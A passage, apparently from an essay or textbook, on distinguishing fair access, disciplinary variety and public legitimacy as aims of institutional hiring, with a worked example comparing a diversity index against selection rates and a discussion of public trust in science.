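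| Fair access | The share of applicants from each group who pass each stage | The variety of disciplines or opinions on the team |
| Public legitimacy | Trust among the people the work affects | The employer's own opinion of its fairness |

Suppose 300 men and 200 women apply for ten posts at a new institute, which hires nine men and one woman, each from a different discipline. Its Blau index for discipline is 0.90, the highest possible for ten people, but it has hired 3% of the men and 0.5% of the women. If sex made no difference to selection, the institute would hire one woman or none only about one time in 20. It may have good reasons for its choices, but the range of disciplines doesn't justify the difference in hiring rates. If it had instead hired five women and five men from a single discipline, the sexes would be equally represented but the Blau index for discipline would be 0.

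Selection rates are not very informative for a single post, so an employer can check its hiring process instead, including where it advertised, whether it asked every finalist the same questions and whether each requirement is necessary for the job. None of these checks involves preferring an applicant because of their group.

Legitimacy differs from the other two aims because it depends on what outsiders think. Most of the public will never read an institute's research, but they may notice who works there. The staff's demographics could therefore affect trust directly, even if they don't predict how the staff think.

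Politics could have the same effect. Duarte and colleagues point out that American liberals and conservatives trusted science about equally until the early 1990s, after which trust fell among conservatives and rose among liberals. They link this to the growing share of liberals in universities, and mention a 2014 bill in the House of Representatives that would have cut National Science Foundation funding for social and behavioral research by 42%. The timing doesn't show that hiring conservatives would have restored trust. To learn what would help, an institute could survey the people its work affects before and after it changes how it recruits.

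An organization that hires people mainly to reassure the public would also have to consider how this affects them. They would have good reason to wonder whether colleagues want them for their work or for their visibility.
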